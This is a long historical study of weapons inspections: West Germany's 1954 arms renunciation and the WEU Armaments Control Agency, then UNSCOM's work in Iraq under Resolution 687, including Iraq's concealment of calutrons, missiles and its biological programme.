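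American investigators reported in 2004 that a group of insurgents in Baghdad had recruited an inexperienced chemist, who tried and failed to make nerve agent and mustard gas. Many people in Iraq had once made both successfully, so the result might have been very different if the insurgents had hired one of them.

### Which measures reduced proliferation

Paperclip, its British and French counterparts and the Soviet removals mainly moved expertise from Germany to the victors. They also made it harder for Germany to rebuild its rocket programme, but Allied troops and the research bans were already preventing that. The United States, the Soviet Union, France and Britain all used German rocket engineers in their own programmes.

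Some of the experts then moved again. Wolfgang Pilz, who had worked on rockets for France, helped Egypt develop missiles in the early 1960s. Brandner also went to Egypt, where he designed a jet engine for its fighter programme.

The most damaging case was that of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviets took from a prisoner-of-war camp to work on centrifuges for enriching uranium. They released him in 1956 after a period away from the project, but he remembered enough to rebuild the machine at the University of Virginia. European companies developed the design further. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a contractor in the Netherlands, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

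The science centres probably did the most to reduce proliferation, even though nobody imposed them. They gave scientists a reason to stay in their own countries, whose governments also wanted to keep them. Detention at Farm Hall worked for a few months on ten people, and none of the measures removed scientists' knowledge of how to build weapons.

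## West Germany's arms renunciation and the Western European Union's inspectors, 1954–1986

By 1950 the Western Allies wanted their former enemies to supply soldiers. They let the arms limits they had imposed on Italy in 1947 lapse. West Germany frightened its neighbours much more than Italy did, so the Allies set new limits for it and created an inspectorate, which checked conventional weapons there for thirty years.

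### Italy's treaty of 1947

Italy's peace treaty of February 1947 capped its army at 185,000 soldiers and 65,000 Carabinieri, or military police. It limited Italy to 200 medium and heavy tanks, banned bombers and guided missiles, and made the country give up its submarines. The Allied ambassadors in Rome could send their military attachés to inspect.

In June 1948 the American embassy reported that Italy was breaking 20 of the treaty's 27 military articles, according to Leopoldo Nuti in Tanner's study. The army had 463 tanks, though some didn't work, and about 80,000 police had illegal military training. But the embassy advised against enforcing the treaty, because Italy might need these forces against an invasion or an uprising. France had wanted the strictest border clauses, but that July it let Italy keep 348 of the 977 fortifications that the treaty required Italy to demolish.

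At the end of 1951 the United States, Britain and France released Italy from the military clauses of its peace treaty. In 1952, after the Soviet Union had vetoed its membership of the United Nations for the fifth time, Italy told the Soviets that it no longer felt bound by the clauses. The Americans had easily found Italy's violations, but by then they cared more about strengthening Italy than about making it comply.

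### The European army that France rejected

West Germany had no army to limit. After the Korean War broke out in 1950, the Americans wanted it to have one, and in 1952 NATO set a target of 90 divisions, which it could not meet without German troops. France did not want a German national army, so its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a joint European army instead. Six countries signed the treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952.

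The treaty forbade any member to make, import or export weapons, or do military research, without permission from a joint commissariat. But according to Dankward Gerhold, who wrote the chapter on West Germany in Tanner's study, the commissariat could give permission only for places west of a line that ran mostly along the Rhine and the Neckar. That excluded most of West Germany, including the Ruhr, without naming the country.

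In return, France would have lost national control of most of its forces, and at the end of August 1954 its National Assembly dropped the treaty without ratifying it. The end of the occupation depended on the same agreements, so West Germany still had neither an army nor sovereignty.

Britain suggested bringing West Germany directly into NATO and adding West Germany and Italy to the Brussels Treaty, an alliance that Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had formed in 1948. One of the treaty's stated aims was to prepare for "renewal by Germany of a policy of aggression". The Foreign Office's *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955) shows that the drafters replaced this aim with a promise to encourage the integration of Europe. The enlarged alliance became the Western European Union (WEU). The protocols took effect on 6 May 1955.

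### What Adenauer renounced

Konrad Adenauer made his declaration at a conference in London on 3 October 1954. He undertook that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and he accepted supervision by the WEU. He also promised not to make certain other weapons there:

- long-range and guided missiles, except small anti-aircraft missiles
- influence mines, which are naval mines that a passing ship sets off without touching them
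- warships of more than 3,000 tons and submarines of more than 350 tons
- warships with unusual types of engine
- strategic bombers

These limits were looser than those in the failed treaty, which had listed all submarines, all military aircraft and warships of 1,500 tons or more. They were also easier to change. The WEU's Council could shorten the list by a two-thirds majority if West Germany asked and NATO's supreme commander in Europe recommended it, but it could not relax the ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons this way.

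Gerhold calls the renunciation "self-imposed" but also describes it as Germany's entrance fee to NATO. The second description is more accurate because, although nobody threatened to invade, the occupation could not end on these terms unless Adenauer made a promise like this.

The protocols controlled dual-use goods loosely. A toxic chemical counted as a weapon only if the quantity exceeded peaceful civilian needs, and the definitions exempted civil and scientific research. Inspections were to apply to finished weapons and their components "and not to processes". The Allies therefore gave up control of research, which they had licensed laboratory by laboratory during the occupation.

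Adenauer's promise not to make these weapons did not cover buying them. In November 1954 a British member of Parliament asked Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, to close this gap with another protocol. Hansard (1954) records Eden's reply that the existing protocol gave the WEU an adequate method of "controlling and limiting" the possession of atomic weapons, which fell short of a ban. West Germany gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons only when it ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. Adenauer had also understood his promise to hold only as long as circumstances stayed basically the same, though no later German government used this to abandon it.

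### The Armaments Control Agency

The WEU's inspection body, the Armaments Control Agency, opened in Paris in June 1955. It had a staff of 52 from the member states, whereas the Allies had sent about a thousand people to Germany in 1920. CVCE's *Armaments control*, part of a history of the WEU, puts the number of experts at about 20, so most of the others were probably support staff.

The Agency began each year by sending every member a questionnaire. Governments had to state how many weapons of each controlled type their forces needed, how many they had on 1 January and where, what they expected to make or buy, and what they would have at the end of December. The controlled types included guns above 90 millimetres, tanks, guided missiles, combat aircraft and larger warships.

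The staff compared the answers with the figures members gave NATO and with their defence budgets. Gerhold says that the budgets were an excellent check that the inspectors of the 1920s had lacked. The Agency also read newspapers, trade journals and advertisements for signs of undeclared production.

It then visited a sample of sites. The rules of May 1956, which Tractatenblad's *Protocol tot wijziging en aanvulling* (1960) prints in full, required it to give the government concerned at least five working days' notice. In special cases the director could shorten this to the time national officials needed to join the visit. The government could warn the depot or factory unless the director asked it not to. Inspectors could question managers, enter workshops and stores, and copy extracts from the accounts.

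A team usually had three members. At a depot they worked backwards from the current records to see whether the stock on 1 January matched the questionnaire, and then counted the weapons. There was normally too much ammunition to count, so they checked some of it at random. Factories were harder to check because output changed with prices and late orders. Admiral Cantù, a former director of the Agency, thought inspectors could reach the necessary accuracy only by returning to the same plant for several years.

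The Agency carried out about 70 inspections a year across all member countries between 1968 and 1973. The Control Commission had averaged about 70 every two and a half days in Germany alone. Hansard (1963) records 20 inspections in West Germany in 1960, 18 in 1961 and 22 in 1962. At these rates, few plants can have had the repeated visits that Cantù thought necessary.

The Agency also had little power over sites that a government had not declared. If the director suspected one, he had to approach the government first and then, if necessary, the WEU's Council. He could then order a visit, but a full inspection had to wait until the site was on the official list. By contrast, an officer of the Control Commission could have gone there the same afternoon. The protocols set no penalty for a serious violation. If the Agency found one, the Council would ask for an explanation and then decide by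 majority vote what to do.

In May 1960 a British minister told Parliament that the Agency had found no production of forbidden weapons in West Germany (Hansard (1960)). This was probably true, but the Agency would have needed luck or a tip to find a small secret programme.

### Which rules applied to everyone

The protocols combined imposed and reciprocal inspection. Only West Germany had lists of weapons it could not make, but French and Dutch depots had to answer the same questionnaire as German ones. The main rules were as follows:

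| Rule | West Germany | Other continental members | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making atomic, biological or chemical weapons | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Making the missiles, mines, ships and bombers on the second list | Banned unless the Council amended the list | Allowed | Allowed |
| Size of land and air forces assigned to NATO on the mainland | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Stocks of heavy conventional weapons | Checked | Checked on the mainland | Checked only on the mainland |
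| Stocks of atomic, biological and chemical weapons | Could not make any | Council sets the level on the mainland | Council sets the level only on the mainland |

The Agency could operate only on the European mainland, which benefited Britain most because its factories at home could not be inspected. The Agency also could not inspect NATO forces and depots on its own authority, and CVCE adds that Britain described its mainland depots as NATO facilities to limit access to them. Agency staff usually accompanied NATO officials instead, which was faster but made the Agency dependent on the armies it was checking.

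Inspectors needed a legal right to enter private factories, and owners needed a way to appeal if inspectors overstepped. The members signed a convention on this in December 1957, but all of them had to ratify it. In a House of Commons debate in May 1960, a Labour member asked whether the whole arrangement was "just a farce" without the convention, and the minister said he thought West Germany had not ratified it. West Germany passed its ratification law in April 1961. France never ratified the convention, and the WEU's own assembly was still complaining about this in 1975.

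This looks odd, because France had insisted more than anyone on controlling German industry. The most likely reason is that the convention would have let inspectors into French factories too. Without the convention, the Agency relied on the goodwill of the companies it inspected. This probably mattered less in West Germany than elsewhere, because the country's own arms control law of 1961 would have let its authorities investigate a company that refused inspection.

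### France's nuclear weapons

Under Protocol III, once a continental member had begun "effective production" of nuclear weapons, a majority of the WEU's Council would decide how many it could keep on the mainland. France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960. A British memorandum of April 1961, which CVCE summarises, argued that the Council now had authority to set such a limit.

The French apparently answered that American nuclear weapons in Europe were outside the WEU's control, that the rule would in practice limit only France, and that the Council could not verify stocks. These were reasonable points, and the first two resembled Germany's complaint in the 1920s. But France had agreed to the rule in 1954, when the rule's main purpose was to make German obligations look less exceptional.

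The Council never set a level for nuclear stocks. According to a question in Hansard (1963), the British government had explained in November 1962 that the Council could not act because France had sent no report on its stocks. Britain had little standing to insist on one. In 1960 it had rejected a recommendation by the WEU's assembly to place its own nuclear force under joint control, because it wanted to be able to use the weapons quickly (CVCE's *The nuclear question*).

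The Agency sometimes missed conventional weapons as well. In 1970 France failed to declare some Mirage V fighters that it had built for Israel and then embargoed. The Agency counted weapons meant for the members' own forces, so aircraft built for export could be left out of its figures even while they were still in France.

### German experts abroad

Adenauer's promise covered only what happened on West German territory, so it did not stop Germans from working on weapons abroad, as Krupp's submarine designers had done in the 1920s. In April 1963, when Wolfgang Pilz and other German rocket engineers were working for Egypt, a member of the British Parliament asked where Germany was training the nuclear scientists it was sending to the Middle East. The member then asked whether Germany was also banned from manufacturing nuclear scientists. Edward Heath, the minister answering, replied to this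 second question that as far as he knew it was not a matter for the Agency, and he was right about the rules. Gerhold notes that some Germans later helped foreign governments produce forbidden weapons, in violation of German law.

### How the limits came off

The WEU changed the list of conventional weapons eleven times, and six of the changes concerned only the navy. Former German naval officers had begun planning a new fleet in 1948 or 1949 and thought the original ceilings far too low. They needed NATO's supreme commander to give the navy a bigger mission, but he was mainly interested in land forces. Gerhold, relying on one of the admirals involved, says that somebody deliberately left a draft letter describing the mission on a desk at the commander's headquarters, as if by accident. A French admiral there helped. The letter came back signed in July 1955, and after difficult negotiations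 the WEU raised the ceilings.

This would have been unthinkable in the 1920s, when French officers were counting German coastal guns. Now France and West Germany were allies, and NATO always wanted more forces than its members were willing to pay for. For the same reason, the ceilings on armies hardly mattered.

In 1968, when a German nuclear-powered merchant ship was about to enter service, the WEU tightened the rules by explicitly banning nuclear propulsion for warships. The 1954 list had allowed steam-driven warships, and nuclear ships use a reactor to make steam, so West Germany could arguably have built a nuclear submarine within the size limit. Gerhold suspects that France, which had just launched its first nuclear submarine, wanted to protect its technological lead.

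The limits began to annoy German industry in the 1970s. Shipyards were short of work after the oil crisis, and foreign navies wanted ships larger than Germany was allowed to build, so some large orders went to neighbouring countries. NATO's supreme commander could recommend changing the limits only to meet NATO's needs, not to help exporters. In 1979 a member of his staff quietly advised the Germans to wait for some NATO studies and base their request on them. They did, arguing that Germany could not help reduce the cost of weapons unless it took part on equal terms. The WEU lifted all the shipbuilding limits in July 1980.

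The Agency itself was another obstacle, because its staff would have little to do once the limits were gone. Governments solved this by promising the Agency new work on disarmament studies and arms co-operation. On 27 June 1984 the WEU removed the last bans on making conventional weapons, and only the Soviet Union protested. The checks on conventional stocks ended on 1 January 1986. The ban on making atomic, biological and chemical weapons continued, as did the Agency's duty to check it. According to the UK Parliament's *Protocol No.IV on the Agency of Western European Union*, the members denounced Protocol IV, the Agency's founding document, in June 2010, and it lapsed a year later.

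### The promise renewed in 1990

The two German states and the four wartime Allies signed a treaty on German unity on 12 September 1990. In Article 3, both German governments reaffirmed that they renounced making, possessing and controlling nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This pledge has no end date and is wider than Adenauer's promise, which covered only manufacture on German soil.

The same article recorded Germany's commitment to reduce the united country's armed forces to 370,000 within three to four years. Germany said it expected other countries to limit their troops in later talks, and they did so in 1992. The German delegation had asked for similar limits on other countries in 1919, but the Allies refused. The treaty created no new inspectorate for Germany. International inspectors were already checking its nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a separate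 treaty of November 1990 let NATO and Warsaw Pact countries inspect one another's conventional forces.

### Why West Germany accepted the controls

The WEU's controls caused very little resentment in West Germany. One explanation is that they were partly reciprocal, so a German depot commander knew that his French counterpart had to open his stores as well. Some evidence supports this. When Germans did complain of discrimination, they objected to the list that applied only to them, not to the questionnaires and inspections they shared with others.

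But the West Germans took more than fifteen years to complain, although the list was one-sided from the start. The arrangement became even less reciprocal in the early 1960s, when France ignored the rule on nuclear stocks and left the 1957 convention unratified. If reciprocity had been essential, German objections should have grown then, but on Gerhold's account they grew when shipyards lost orders.

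Weak inspection better explains the lack of friction. The inspectors made only about twenty visits a year in the whole country, usually by appointment, which gave West Germans little to resent. But weak inspection also makes cheating easier, so it can't explain why West Germany apparently didn't cheat. The alliance is a much better explanation for that. Unlike Germany under Seeckt, West Germany could legally buy most of the weapons it could not make, had the protection of American troops and nuclear weapons, and had allies who kept asking it to arm faster.

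The effect of the Soviet threat is hard to separate from that of the alliance, which was formed to counter it. Italy, a rough comparison, joined NATO in 1949, faced the same threat and had even less to fear from inspectors, but its government resented the 1947 treaty and pressed for its removal. So an alliance and a common enemy were not enough to make one-sided limits acceptable, though Italy's anger over its lost territory makes the comparison less exact. Italy had also received its limits as a punishment, despite fighting on the Allied side since 1943, while West Germany accepted its own in exchange for the end of the occupation and a place in NATO. This exchange probably did more than reciprocity to make the controls acceptable, though reciprocity must have made them easier to defend at home.

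Gerhold thinks the system worked because West Germany wanted to prove it was complying, and he doubts it could be a model for agreements between opponents. The British minister who defended the Agency in May 1960 was asked whether its experience would help the East–West disarmament talks then under way. He replied that there was "considerable difference" between inspecting "a friend and ally" and inspecting a political opponent.

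## Iraq under Resolution 687, 1991–1995

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the following February a coalition led by the United States drove it out but did not go on to Baghdad. Saddam Hussein remained president and kept much of his army, which had used chemical weapons against Iran and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council offered a ceasefire on condition that Iraq give up its most dangerous weapons. Twelve members voted for the resolution, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq accepted three days later.

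### What Iraq had to declare and give up

The disarmament terms are in paragraphs 8 to 13 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991). Paragraph 8 required Iraq to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless" of its chemical weapons, biological weapons and ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, along with their main parts and the factories that made them. For chemical and biological weapons, this included research facilities. Paragraph 9 gave Iraq fifteen days to declare what it had and where, and required it to admit inspectors. Paragraph 10 required Iraq to promise never to acquire such weapons again, and in it the Council asked for a long-term monitoring plan.

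Paragraphs 11 to 13 dealt with nuclear weapons. Iraq had promised not to build any when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It now had to hand over all material that could be used in a bomb, and give up the related research and equipment.

The Council allowed 45 days to plan the inspections and another 45 to carry out most of the disarmament. This schedule was about as optimistic as the three months allowed by the Treaty of Versailles, and the inspectors stayed until December 1998.

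The resolution set no permanent limit on Iraq's army, tanks or aircraft. Partly for this reason, Molander, a Swedish diplomat who worked for the inspectors, considered the terms much less of a punishment than Versailles in his 1992 chapter, *The United Nations and the Elimination of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*. But the narrower ban created a problem, because Iraq could still make missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, and a factory that makes short-range missiles can also help make longer-range ones.

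Paragraph 14 described Iraq's disarmament as a step towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. This was as vague as the preamble to Part V, but the resolution also promised Iraq that the embargo on its exports would lapse once the Council agreed that it had done everything in paragraphs 8 to 13.

### Two inspectorates

The Council created the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to deal with the chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. It gave the nuclear inspections to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already checked nuclear plants around the world. UNSCOM alone could choose undeclared sites for inspection, including nuclear ones, so governments sent their intelligence to UNSCOM. The IAEA's inspectors knew about nuclear fuel, not warheads, so UNSCOM also had to find experts on bomb design, who came from the nuclear powers' weapons laboratories.

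Molander says this arrangement worked well, partly because Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, and Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, were both Swedish diplomats. But in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996), an American who had served as an UNSCOM inspector, describes turf battles that were at times "openly hostile" and argues that UNSCOM should have led all the inspections. Tucker's account is probably more accurate, because Molander was still close to the work and had more reason to be tactful.

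UNSCOM had 21 members, but they met only twice in 1991. Ekeus made the decisions himself and answered only to the Security Council. This avoided the voting quarrels that had slowed the Control Commission. His New York office seldom had more than 30 people. Governments lent him experts, who assembled in Bahrain for each mission, spent one to five weeks in Iraq and then went home. By the end of 1991 the inspectors had completed 23 missions and visited about 120 sites. The Control Commission had worked much faster, but it seldom had information as good as UNSCOM's on where to go.

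Molander cites the choice of a chairman from Sweden, which had not fought in the war, as evidence that UNSCOM was impartial. This was a real difference from the Control Commission, but the inspections were still imposed. UNSCOM also depended heavily on a few governments for experts, aircraft and intelligence, including the United States, which had led the war. Germany, whose hangars Allied officers had searched seventy years earlier, was among the most helpful and provided transport aircraft, helicopters and pilots.

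### Any site and any document

Resolution 687 required Iraq to accept inspection but hardly explained what inspectors could do. UN officials wrote the details themselves and sent them to Baghdad on 6 May 1991 as a proposed exchange of letters. Iraq objected that they infringed its sovereignty, then gave in under pressure from the Council. The letters took effect on 14 May, and the first inspection began the same day. Inspectors could now:

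- enter any site in Iraq without notice, whether or not Iraq had declared it
- demand documents and data, and keep them
- interview Iraqi personnel
- take photographs from the ground and the air
- collect samples and send them abroad for analysis
- install cameras and other monitoring equipment

According to the White House, Iraq also guaranteed the inspectors "unrestricted freedom of entry and exit without delay or hindrance".

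Iraq's first declarations were badly incomplete. On 15 August the Council voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 707, as *UN Demands Full Iraqi Disclosure of Weapons Programs* (1991) reported. The resolution demanded "full, final and complete" disclosure, confirmed the right to make surveillance flights and told Iraq to stop nearly all nuclear activity. Iraq could not move or destroy nuclear equipment without UNSCOM's consent. In September Iraq refused to let UNSCOM use its own helicopters, and the coalition seriously considered sending military forces to protect the flights. Iraq backed down on 24 September.

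The UN Security Council approved the plans for long-term monitoring in Resolution 715, of 11 October 1991. Inspectors would keep the right to go anywhere at any time, and Iraq would have to declare equipment and materials that could serve a forbidden programme. The resolution also called for a system to track future sales of such goods to Iraq, and for progress reports at least every six months. Unlike the League of Nations, the Council had inspectors for long-term monitoring, but Iraq called the plans unlawful and did not accept them until 26 November 1993.

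### Ordering weapons to be destroyed

The Control Commission had to refer refusals to its superiors. In Iraq, the chief inspector on site could order officials to destroy an item. Iraq could object in writing, and Ekeus would then decide.

UNSCOM's rules of October 1991 also dealt with dual-use equipment much better than Part V had. Iraq lost any machine it had used, or meant to use, in a forbidden programme unless it asked in writing to keep the machine for something else. UNSCOM would not release anything for military use, even if that use was legal. It would also consider whether Iraq already had plenty of similar machines or could lawfully import another. Iraq therefore had to justify keeping a machine, whereas inspectors in the 1920s had to argue that a machine was war material.

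Iraq had bought ten heavy trailers to carry missile launchers and had converted six of them. The launching equipment was destroyed, but UNSCOM let Iraq keep all ten trailers for other purposes. In November 1997 Iraq said that one had been stolen.

Iraq did most of the dangerous work of destroying its chemical weapons itself. In early 1992 its personnel blew up 463 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin at Khamisiyah, in southern Iraq, while UNSCOM supervised. Some of the munitions were leaking too badly to move. For the rest, Iraq offered to build an incinerator at Muthanna, its main chemical weapons site. UNSCOM's advisers were sceptical, but Molander led a mission that recommended exploring the offer and testing the plant. By June 1994 UNSCOM had finished destroying large quantities of chemical agents and the equipment for making them.

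Iraq was much less willing to destroy expensive machinery that still worked. In February 1992 it refused to scrap a long list of missile-making equipment, and it still refused after a visit by Ekeus. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, went to New York to argue with the Council. American warships moved in the Gulf, and on 19 March Iraq agreed. Ekeus could order destruction on his own authority, but he still needed governments to threaten Iraq when it refused.

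### Photographs from above

Aircraft and satellites partly answered Foch's objection that inspectors would see only what their hosts showed them. Governments showed UNSCOM satellite photographs of suspect sites, but the photographs were secret, so its staff could not keep them or compare them with later ones. The United States therefore lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, which began regular flights in September 1991. American pilots flew it, but UNSCOM chose the targets and kept the photographs. Iraq acknowledged each notice of a flight and regularly protested about the "U.S. spy-plane".

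Photographs could also mislead. In July 1991 UNSCOM learned of what looked like undeclared missiles at a base in central Iraq, and a team arrived within 48 hours. The missiles were decoys, but the inspectors had them destroyed anyway so that nobody would count them from the air again.

### Chasing the calutrons

The most important early discovery was of calutrons, machines that enrich uranium. A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. Atoms of uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb, are slightly lighter and curve more tightly, so operators can collect them separately. The Americans had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project but later preferred more efficient methods.

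Few American photo analysts in 1991 knew what a calutron looked like, and they could not explain the large saucer-shaped objects they had seen in pictures of Iraq. Iraq had also disguised the main plant, at Tarmiya. The plant had no security fence because it stood inside a larger military zone, and an underground cable supplied its electricity from a substation several kilometres away. Iraq had imported the calutron magnets, about 4.5 metres across, as rough castings from a European foundry and finished them at home.

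In June 1991 a human source explained what the saucers were and helped the inspectors understand samples from an earlier visit. Iraq had meanwhile loaded the magnets onto flatbed trucks at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, and driven them to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib. An IAEA team saw them but could not enter the barracks, and the trucks had gone by the time Iraq opened the gates.

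American satellites found the trucks at a military transport depot in Fallujah. UNSCOM's office in New York sent the location to the team over a secure link, and on 28 June the inspectors reached Fallujah just as the trucks were leaving. The inspectors drove after the trucks, taking photographs, until Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over their heads.

The Council condemned Iraq and sent a high-level mission to Baghdad. By 5 July Iraq had promised inspectors immediate access to sites and the right to stop moving vehicles. It had first claimed that the magnets were scientific instruments and that Tarmiya was used to test transformers, but it now admitted enriching uranium. Inspectors later seized the equipment, which was destroyed under supervision.

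The IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty for years and missed the whole weapons programme. Those inspections gave it little chance to look anywhere else. The inspections imposed under Resolution 687 uncovered the programme within weeks, partly because inspectors had the right to enter any site. They also had help from a human source, without whom they might have looked at a calutron and not known what it was.

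### Four days in a car park

A human source also told UNSCOM where to find documents on the design of a nuclear weapon. In late September 1991 the sixth IAEA team, led by the American David Kay, searched for them in Baghdad. The inspectors found a large collection, but Iraqi officials took some of the papers back. The team then found a second set and refused to hand it over. On 24 September Iraqi soldiers stopped the inspectors from leaving the car park with the documents and microfilm.

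The soldiers said the inspectors could go if they left the papers behind. The inspectors stayed for four days. Kay used the team's satellite telephone to talk to journalists as well as his superiors. The president of the Security Council declared that UNSCOM alone could decide which documents to inspect, and later threatened that Council members would take action. Iraq then let the team leave with the papers, which showed that it had been working on an advanced design for a bomb.

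Unlike the Control Commission, which had to ask for records, the inspectors in Iraq could take them, and the Council was united enough to support them within days. But documents are easy to move, and some delays gave Iraq time to move them. In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of its agriculture ministry, where UNSCOM believed Iraq had stored missile records. Tucker says the standoff lasted 17 days, while a United Nations chronology suggests about three weeks. When the inspectors entered, they found signs that somebody had removed things during the standoff.

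Iraq also found ways to learn where inspectors were going. Its agents bugged their hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and placed spies on their staff. Inspectors who wanted to use a helicopter had to give 15 hours' notice so that Iraq could stand down its air defences. They specified a large block of airspace instead of a destination, but this still helped Iraq guess where they were going.

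After 1992, surprise visits repeatedly found nothing. Tucker attributes this partly to Iraqi spying, which is reasonable, since some sites had obviously been cleaned just before the inspectors came. But there was also less to find, because Iraq had already destroyed many of the weapons.

### The weapons Iraq destroyed in secret

In April 1991 Iraq decided to keep about two-thirds of its long-range missiles. It declared the others, and in early July UNSCOM watched it destroy 48 of them. Later that month Iraq secretly destroyed most of the missiles it had kept, along with chemical and biological weapons. Its soldiers blew up missiles and warheads, buried the remains in the desert, and melted down some of the parts.

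Iraq admitted this on 19 March 1992, the day it gave in over the missile-making equipment. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) reproduces UNSCOM's comparison of what Iraq had declared in 1991 and what it had held back:

| Weapons | Declared in 1991 | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional warheads | 18 | 83 |
| Chemical and biological warheads | 30 | 45 |
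| Launchers not in service | 5 | 9 |

Resolution 687 required Iraq to get rid of these weapons under international supervision. Iraq did much of what the Council wanted by destroying them, but it did so without inspectors present. Iraq now said the missiles no longer existed, and UNSCOM had to work out from scraps of metal whether this was true. In a letter of November 1997, Iraq said it had kept no written or visual records because it had not foreseen that it "needed to prove the destruction to anybody". This is hard to believe, given that the resolution required supervision.

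Some records did exist. In late 1995 Iraq gave UNSCOM an inventory of the missiles it had destroyed. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led weapons-search team, recovered Iraqi papers listing the serial numbers of all 819 Scuds Iraq had imported. Iraq had reportedly never shown these papers to the United Nations, though they would have helped its case.

Iraq made the inspectors' work harder by tampering with the remains of destroyed weapons, moving pieces between sites, removing some and adding others. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that in 1992 Iraq dug up missile-engine parts from a site near Tikrit and melted most of them to hide its progress in making engines. UNSCOM could account for only 12 of the about 100 tons of material that Iraq said it had destroyed there.

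UNSCOM used aerial photographs to expose some of Iraq's false accounts. Iraq said it had destroyed several launchers at Bismayah in July 1991. UNSCOM marked the places with crosses visible from the air, compared them with its pictures from that July, and saw no sign of destruction. In August 1997, after coaching its witnesses in the false version for years, Iraq changed the claimed date to October 1991.

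### Counting 819 missiles

UNSCOM could count Iraq's missiles better than any other part of its arsenal, since nearly all of them had come from one supplier. The Soviet Union had sold Iraq 819 Scuds, and Iraq had modified more than half of these into the Al Hussein, a version with a range of about 650 kilometres. The supplier gave UNSCOM details of its deliveries and the serial numbers of engines, so the inspectors had a baseline that did not depend on Iraq.

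They then tried to establish what had happened to every missile. UNSCOM published its results in a January 1999 report, which the Dutch and Slovenian ambassadors circulated to all UN members. The figures below come from Türk and van Walsum's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999).

| What happened to the missiles | Number | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
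| Used in the war with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation of some firings |
| Used in tests, 1985–90 | 69 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation of some tests |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation of nearly all |
| Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors watched |
| Destroyed secretly, July and October 1991 | 85 | Remains of 83 engines |
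| **Total** | **819** | |

According to FAS, Ekeus still could not account for 200 of the missiles in March 1993. UNSCOM dug up the remains of the secretly destroyed ones in 1996 and 1997 and identified engines from all but two. In November 1997 its members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 had been "effectively accounted for".

This was excellent work, but the figure is less certain than it looks. Inspectors saw 48 missiles destroyed and found the remains of another 83, together only 16 per cent of the total. They relied mainly on Iraqi documents for the other 686. If Iraq had overstated the number it used against Iran by just 1 per cent, it could have kept five missiles, more than the two that UNSCOM reported missing. UNSCOM had reason to worry about such errors, because in 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi document suggesting that Iraq had overstated its use of chemical bombs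 in the 1980s by about 6,000.

The table also leaves out missiles that Iraq made itself. The late 1995 inventory listed seven of these as destroyed by Iraq, but UNSCOM never found their remains. FAS says in one place that Iraq had produced 80 Scud-like missiles, and in another that it had made about 80 major engine subsystems and rejected 53 as unfit. The lower estimate of Iraq's abilities seems more likely, because Iraq could assemble only a limited number of engines by the end of 1990.

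UNSCOM also could not find the remains of about 50 conventional warheads, or confirm that Iraq had destroyed more than 500 tonnes of fuel that only the banned missiles used. It could give good reasons to think that Iraq had few or no Scuds left, but it could not have proved that there were none, even with more digging.

### The biological programme that inspectors missed

In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons programme. In August it told the first biological inspection team that it had done some research "for defensive military purposes". About two weeks before that team visited Salman Pak, a research site near Baghdad, Iraq demolished the buildings that had housed fermenters and a chamber for testing germs as aerosols. It bulldozed the ground and burned the files.

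Molander wrote in 1992 that destroying Iraq's biological weapons capabilities "has not posed any problem". He believed bombing had destroyed the main facilities. UNSCOM had inspected about a dozen other sites, including a plant that made vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, and had found no link between them and the military. Molander also thought estimates of the programme were often exaggerated, and complained that governments kept to their own figures when inspectors found nothing.

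Iraq later admitted that it had made botulinum toxin, an extremely strong poison, at its foot-and-mouth vaccine plant. It had also made thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, a factory in the desert south-west of Baghdad. UNSCOM knew about the factory but left it standing until 1996. Iraq said it made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide there. Many inspectors had believed that nobody would make anthrax at Al Hakam because it lacked the equipment to protect the workers. They had assumed that Iraq would take the same precautions as a Western laboratory.

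UNSCOM had clues that Iraq's account was false. Iraq said that only ten scientists had worked on its defensive programme, but UNSCOM noticed that the list had leaders and technicians and almost nobody in between. The real number of scientists and senior technicians was more than 150. A drier at Al Hakam produced particles too fine to settle on crops, as a pesticide should, but about the right size for people to inhale.

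The best evidence came from invoices. Laboratories grow bacteria in growth medium, which they buy as a powder. According to Tucker, UNSCOM learned from Western suppliers that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of it in 1988 alone. The inspectors could account for only 22 tons. Iraq said that it had sent the other 17 tons to four regional health clinics, and that all four had burned down in riots after the war.

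UNSCOM checked this story against what hospitals use. Iraq's hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms of growth medium a year, so 17 tons would have lasted them at least 85 years. Hospitals also buy it in packets of a kilogram or less, because it spoils quickly once opened, but Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Most of it was a type that hospitals don't normally use but that was suitable for growing anthrax.

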